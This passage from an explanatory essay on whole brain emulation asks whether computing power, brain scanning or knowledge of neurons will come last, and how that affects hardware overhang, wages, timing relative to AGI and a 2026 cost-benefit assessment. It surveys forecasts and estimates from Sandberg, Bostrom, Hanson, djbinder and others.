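It would be much smaller where the models leave something out. Choosing good experiments can quickly narrow a list of candidates to the right one, but only if the right one is on the list. Models of the worm left out neuropeptides, for example, so no set of values for its synapses could have been fully correct. AI could help in such cases by noticing that every candidate fails and proposing new mechanisms. Agents can already generate many hypotheses, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies testing them as the new bottleneck. Testing a hypothesis about a synapse usually requires living tissue.

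## What follows for brain emulation if knowledge comes last

Whichever of computing power, scanning and component knowledge comes last sets the date of the first human emulation. Which one it is also affects how much warning people get and how many emulations they can afford to run once the first one works.

### Gradual or sudden arrival

Sandberg and Bostrom expected plenty of warning if computing came last. Researchers would already know how to scan and model a brain, so they would emulate small animals first and move on to larger ones as computers improved.

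A fly has about 120 million synapses and a human about 10<sup>15</sup>, roughly 8 million times as many. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and budgets stay the same, a human emulation would come 46 years after a fly emulation and 20 years after a mouse emulation. Larger budgets would shorten these gaps. A team with 1,000 times the mouse project's budget could run a human emulation in the same year as the mouse emulation.

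If knowledge of the brain comes last, emulation could arrive much more suddenly. Computers and scanners would keep improving while biologists looked for the missing knowledge. Once they found it, even a small project with modest computers could move quickly from emulating simple brains to emulating complex ones. Sandberg and Bostrom worried that society would then have little time to consider human emulation before it arrived.

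| Last input | How human emulation arrives | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | After a series of larger and larger animals | Spending on computers |
| Scanning, because microscopes are too slow | When someone pays for enough microscopes | Spending on microscopes |
| Scanning, because images lack information the model needs | Possibly suddenly | Invention of a better method |
| Component knowledge | Possibly suddenly | Research, which money speeds up less reliably |

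In the first two cases, investors and governments would largely control when emulation arrives. They would have much less control in the other two.

### Testing on small animals

A team that suddenly had the missing knowledge would still need to test it. The roadmap's milestones run from the worm through an insect or snail to a small mammal, a large mammal and a human. At the insect stage, researchers could train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation responded as the animal had learned to.

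In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), LessWrong forum user djbinder gives a practical reason for testing. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovers it missed an important molecule can't go back and look for it. djbinder allows two to four months to scan, emulate and check at least one mouse, assuming that very advanced AI does the analysis. With today's microscopes, the imaging alone would take years.

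Testing would therefore spread the sudden arrival of emulations over a quick series of animals. The speed of that series would depend on what knowledge had been missing. A general rule for how synapses change during learning might work in many species, so discovering it could make it possible to emulate several species' brains at once. But if biologists had not known the properties of thousands of cell types, they would have to measure many of them again in each species, and emulations would arrive gradually even though knowledge came last.

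The sudden step also requires scans of large brains, or at least a cheap way to make them. If biologists had all the necessary knowledge in 2050, a human emulation would probably still have to wait for a scan, because on the long-run trend the cost of a human wiring map falls to $1 billion only in about 2095. A sudden step from fly to mouse is more plausible, because a mouse map may soon be affordable.

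### An example of hardware overhang

Suppose that in 2040, $10 million buys just enough computing power to run one human emulation in real time, but nobody knows how to build one until 2060. If price-performance doubles every two years, it will double ten times in those 20 years, and the same $10 million will run 1,024 copies in 2060.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Copies for $10 million in 2060 |
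|---|---|
| No change | 1,024 |
| Price-performance doubles every three years | 102 |
| Price-performance stops improving in 2050 | 32 |
| An emulation needs 100 times as much computing as expected | 10 |
| An emulation needs 10,000 times as much | 0.1 |

The last row is the difference between a spiking network and electrophysiology in the roadmap, and it would more than cancel 20 years of progress. If knowledge comes late, the computing requirement may also be high, since one reason for the delay could be that simple models of neurons don't work. The largest overhangs in Sandberg's simulations combine a long wait with a simple model, and those two may rarely occur together.

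The example also works only if memory gets cheaper as fast as processing and there are enough machines and electricity for all the copies. The copies would all come from one scan of one person, whereas emulating a thousand different people would require a thousand scans.

A project could instead run fewer copies faster. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) assumes that the cost of an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about ten million times human speed. On that assumption, $10 million in 2060 would buy 1,024 copies at normal speed, about 200 at five times normal speed, or one at 1,024 times normal speed.

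By djbinder's estimate, an emulation on current hardware could not run much faster than five times human speed. The model needs an update for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the processors have to finish one update before they start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds for each update, but the arithmetic alone takes about 11. More processors would shorten the arithmetic, but at a hundred times human speed, each update would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Future hardware may raise this limit, but an overhang would probably make it easier to run many copies than one extremely fast mind.

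There may already be a small overhang. At the chips' peak speed, $1 billion buys about 130 times the computing power that the roadmap's spiking model of a human brain requires. In djbinder's estimate, which uses neurons with five compartments, memory is the main limit, so one emulation needs the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A billion dollars buys the processing speed of about 130,000 H100s, which would be enough for 3 to 13 emulations if memory came in the same proportion.

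### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They were replying to researchers who expected cheap computers as powerful as the human brain to lead to human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg (2010) summarises their reply in *Why early singularities are softer*.

If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford. They can't run many more copies until they get more hardware, so the growth of computing at first limits any rapid self-improvement by AI. If software is the obstacle, computers will be well past the necessary level by the time someone writes the program, and its makers can then run many copies at once or a much faster version. An early arrival should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one sharp. Sandberg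 found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth. He added that the same applies to brain emulation if neuroscience is the obstacle.

The argument assumes that the software is of little use until it is complete. AI developed differently, because companies could sell imperfect models and so kept buying and using more computing power. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate that the effective computing power behind AI would grow about 100,000-fold in four years, counting better algorithms as well as hardware and spending. Much of any overhang disappears when developers use spare hardware as it becomes available.

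Emulation fits the argument better than AI does, because few people would pay for an incomplete emulation. A partly correct model of a mouse may interest neuroscientists and drug companies, but it can't do a person's job, so it is unlikely to attract enough money to use up the spare hardware.

### The effect on wages

The size of the overhang matters in Hanson's economic argument because an employer could copy a trained emulation as often as the available hardware allowed, whereas raising and training a worker takes decades. Hanson expected human wages to fall to the cost of the machines competing with people, and thought the economy might double every month or week instead of every 15 years. In Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he based his expectation of a sudden change partly on history. Growth sped up more than a hundredfold when farming replaced foraging and again when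 industry replaced farming. Each change took less time than one doubling of the old economy.

That pattern comes from two transitions, so it is weak evidence about a third. The argument about wages is stronger, and we can use it to estimate roughly how much warning people would get. djbinder estimates that running an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour at current prices, while a senior knowledge worker costs $200 an hour. Computing would have to become 200 times cheaper to close that gap, which would take about 15 years if computing per dollar doubled every two years. Workers would have those 15 years to prepare if the first emulation arrived at $40,000 an hour, but if missing knowledge delayed it by 20 years, it would cost about $39 an hour when it arrived.

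Hanson has advised people to spread their resources in case wages fall suddenly while the returns to capital and real estate rise. On these figures, that advice matters most if knowledge comes last, assuming AI has not already taken over the same work more cheaply.

### What money can speed up

Extra money expands computing and scanning facilities more readily than it produces understanding, and Sandberg's 2010 summary explains why. Some experiments can't begin until others have finished, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

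Investment may also come late. The roadmap predicts that large companies will invest only after researchers have demonstrated the key technologies, and only if the companies can own what they develop. They would then mostly scale up methods that already work. If investors wait for the knowledge and then spend heavily, they make its late arrival more sudden.

Even so, money can buy some component knowledge. djbinder describes a programme that would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and measure how their molecules had changed. Each batch of neurons would take one to three months to mature. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation needs. The resulting rules would mostly apply to everyone, because people's brains probably differ more in their wiring than in how their neurons work. The field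 might therefore pay for this knowledge only once, even though each brain would need its own scan.

djbinder estimates that the world spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on emulation, and that new laboratories and trained staff take years to build up. Funding would therefore have to grow gradually, since a sudden gift of a billion dollars would be hard to spend well. Shulman and Sandberg's argument implies that anyone who wants emulation to arrive gradually should fund neuroscience and scanning early, before cheaper computers enlarge the overhang. If a spiking network is enough, it is already too late to avoid an overhang for the human brain. If emulation needs electrophysiology, about 13 years remain before $1 billion buys enough computing power.

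### Whether AI arrives first

AI developers don't need to know how real neurons work, so slow progress in neuroscience gives them more time to build human-level AI before anyone emulates a brain. Futurism's *New Insights On When Humanity Will Reach Singularity* reports that Hanson expected emulations to come before other human-level AI. That now looks unlikely, because AI systems already do a wide range of skilled work and nobody has emulated a worm.

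Schons estimates that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Both estimates are optimistic and depend on first emulating a brain with under a million neurons. He thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. djbinder expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people do, will probably arrive within five to ten years.

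Koene saw emulation research as a hedge in case AI stopped improving. If AI companies built computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion and still had no AGI, he argued, further progress might have to come from insights into the human brain. He wrote in June 2024 that the outcome would be clear within a few years. AI has kept improving rapidly since then, so the case for this hedge is weaker, though companies have not yet completed the growth in computing he described.

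Others worry that brain research will speed up AI before it produces an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that an efficient simulation of the cortex's circuits and learning rules might work as a general learning system. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to the whole field on the grounds that researchers must understand parts of the brain before they can emulate all of it, and AI developers could use that understanding in systems that lack a person's values. Filling gaps with machine learning would add to the danger, because a program can find a rule that works but isn't the one human brains use.

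A reply to that essay mostly agrees but makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics, which it calls beneficial. The distinction is reasonable, since a wiring map doesn't directly reveal how a brain learns. The danger would then be greatest if the learning rules were the last thing missing, because their discovery would be useful for both emulation and AI.

djbinder thinks the effect would be tiny. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and spending $100 million on emulation would be expected to bring AGI forward by only about a day. That estimate extrapolates from past contributions, so it tells us less about the chance of one unusually important discovery.

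### The 2026 assessment

djbinder's main question was whether emulation could make the arrival of AGI safer. The answer was probably not, because emulation would come too late even if AGI helped to build it. AI could design experiments and trace neurons almost for free, but it couldn't remove the time that chemistry, cell growth and imaging take.

| Step after AGI arrives | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
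| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain and build the model | 2–4 months |

These steps would take 7 to 20 months in total if none overlap. djbinder estimates about six months at the very best, and more likely over a year.

The scanning estimate uses expansion microscopy. At the speed of the best current demonstration, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Optics that are 56 times faster already exist, but their resolution is too low. If engineers can reach that speed at the required resolution, 16,000 microscopes could image a brain in a year, with perhaps $1–2 billion of components and 1,000–2,000 laboratory workers. Finishing in two months would take 96,000 microscopes. Preparing the tissue would still take several weeks, regardless of the number of microscopes.

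Scanning a living brain looks much harder. An emulation needs detail down to about 15 nanometres, while the best microscopes that work in living tissue resolve about 1,000 nanometres and reach only a millimetre deep. djbinder doubts that even a superintelligent AI could find a fundamentally better method, but admits not having looked very hard for one. The physical limits are therefore a good reason to expect a delay of months, but a weaker reason to rule out a better method altogether.

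The assessment also finds emulations too expensive to compete with AI. The 20,000 H100s needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper chips would not change this comparison much, because they would also make AI cheaper.

Finally, djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would make emulation arrive about 0.3 months sooner. The speedup matters only if governments have paused AI development and the pause would otherwise have collapsed just before emulations were ready. Multiplying the chances gives a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million. Two of these chances, that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree to a pause, are guesses of 10% each. If both were 30%, the benefit would be nine times as large.

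The assessment seems to have drawn little discussion. One commenter agreed that emulation is unlikely to help with the risks of AGI and called it a bad investment. The argument that emulation could help is older than the assessment. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion that included Sandberg, considers emulating AI safety researchers and running them faster. An emulated person might also be easier to trust than an AI system because they started out as a human being.

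djbinder replies to this kind of proposal that a fivefold speed-up is modest, and that small errors in the model could change someone's judgement as drugs do. That objection is strongest for the first emulations. Researchers could test later ones over longer periods, but by then the most important decisions about AI might already have been made.

### Signs to watch for

A forecaster can learn which input is likely to come last by watching how the small-animal models fail.

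| Observation | What is probably missing |
|---|---|
| Small-animal emulations work, and larger ones follow as computers get cheaper | Computing power |
| Emulations work for every animal with a complete scan, but larger brains have no scans | Scanning |
| Complete scans and spare computing exist, but the models fail their tests | Component knowledge, or the measurements behind it |

The fruit fly currently fits the third row. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how programmers put versions of the fly's wiring into games and web browsers within weeks, so they clearly had enough computing power. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Eon Systems' model can't form a memory because it has no rules for changing its synapses. That failure is better evidence of how well the brain is understood than the model's walking and grooming,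 which were pre-programmed.

How projects divide their budgets is another sign. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). This suggests they consider data more urgent than faster computers. But such a model could succeed as a simulation without being an emulation, so its success would not show that we know enough to emulate a brain.

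The first wiring map of a whole mouse brain will help show what is holding back emulation of mammals. If modellers soon use it to build an emulated mouse that behaves and learns normally, scanning was probably the main obstacle. If they still have no faithful emulation years later, as with the worm, knowledge or other measurements are probably missing, and a later discovery could suddenly make a mouse emulation possible.

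An earlier sign could come from a fly. Researchers could train it to avoid a smell, scan its brain, and test whether the emulation avoided the same smell and could learn to avoid another. Success would mean that they knew most of the rules a fly's synapses follow, and that mouse emulation was probably being held up by the lack of a brain scan.
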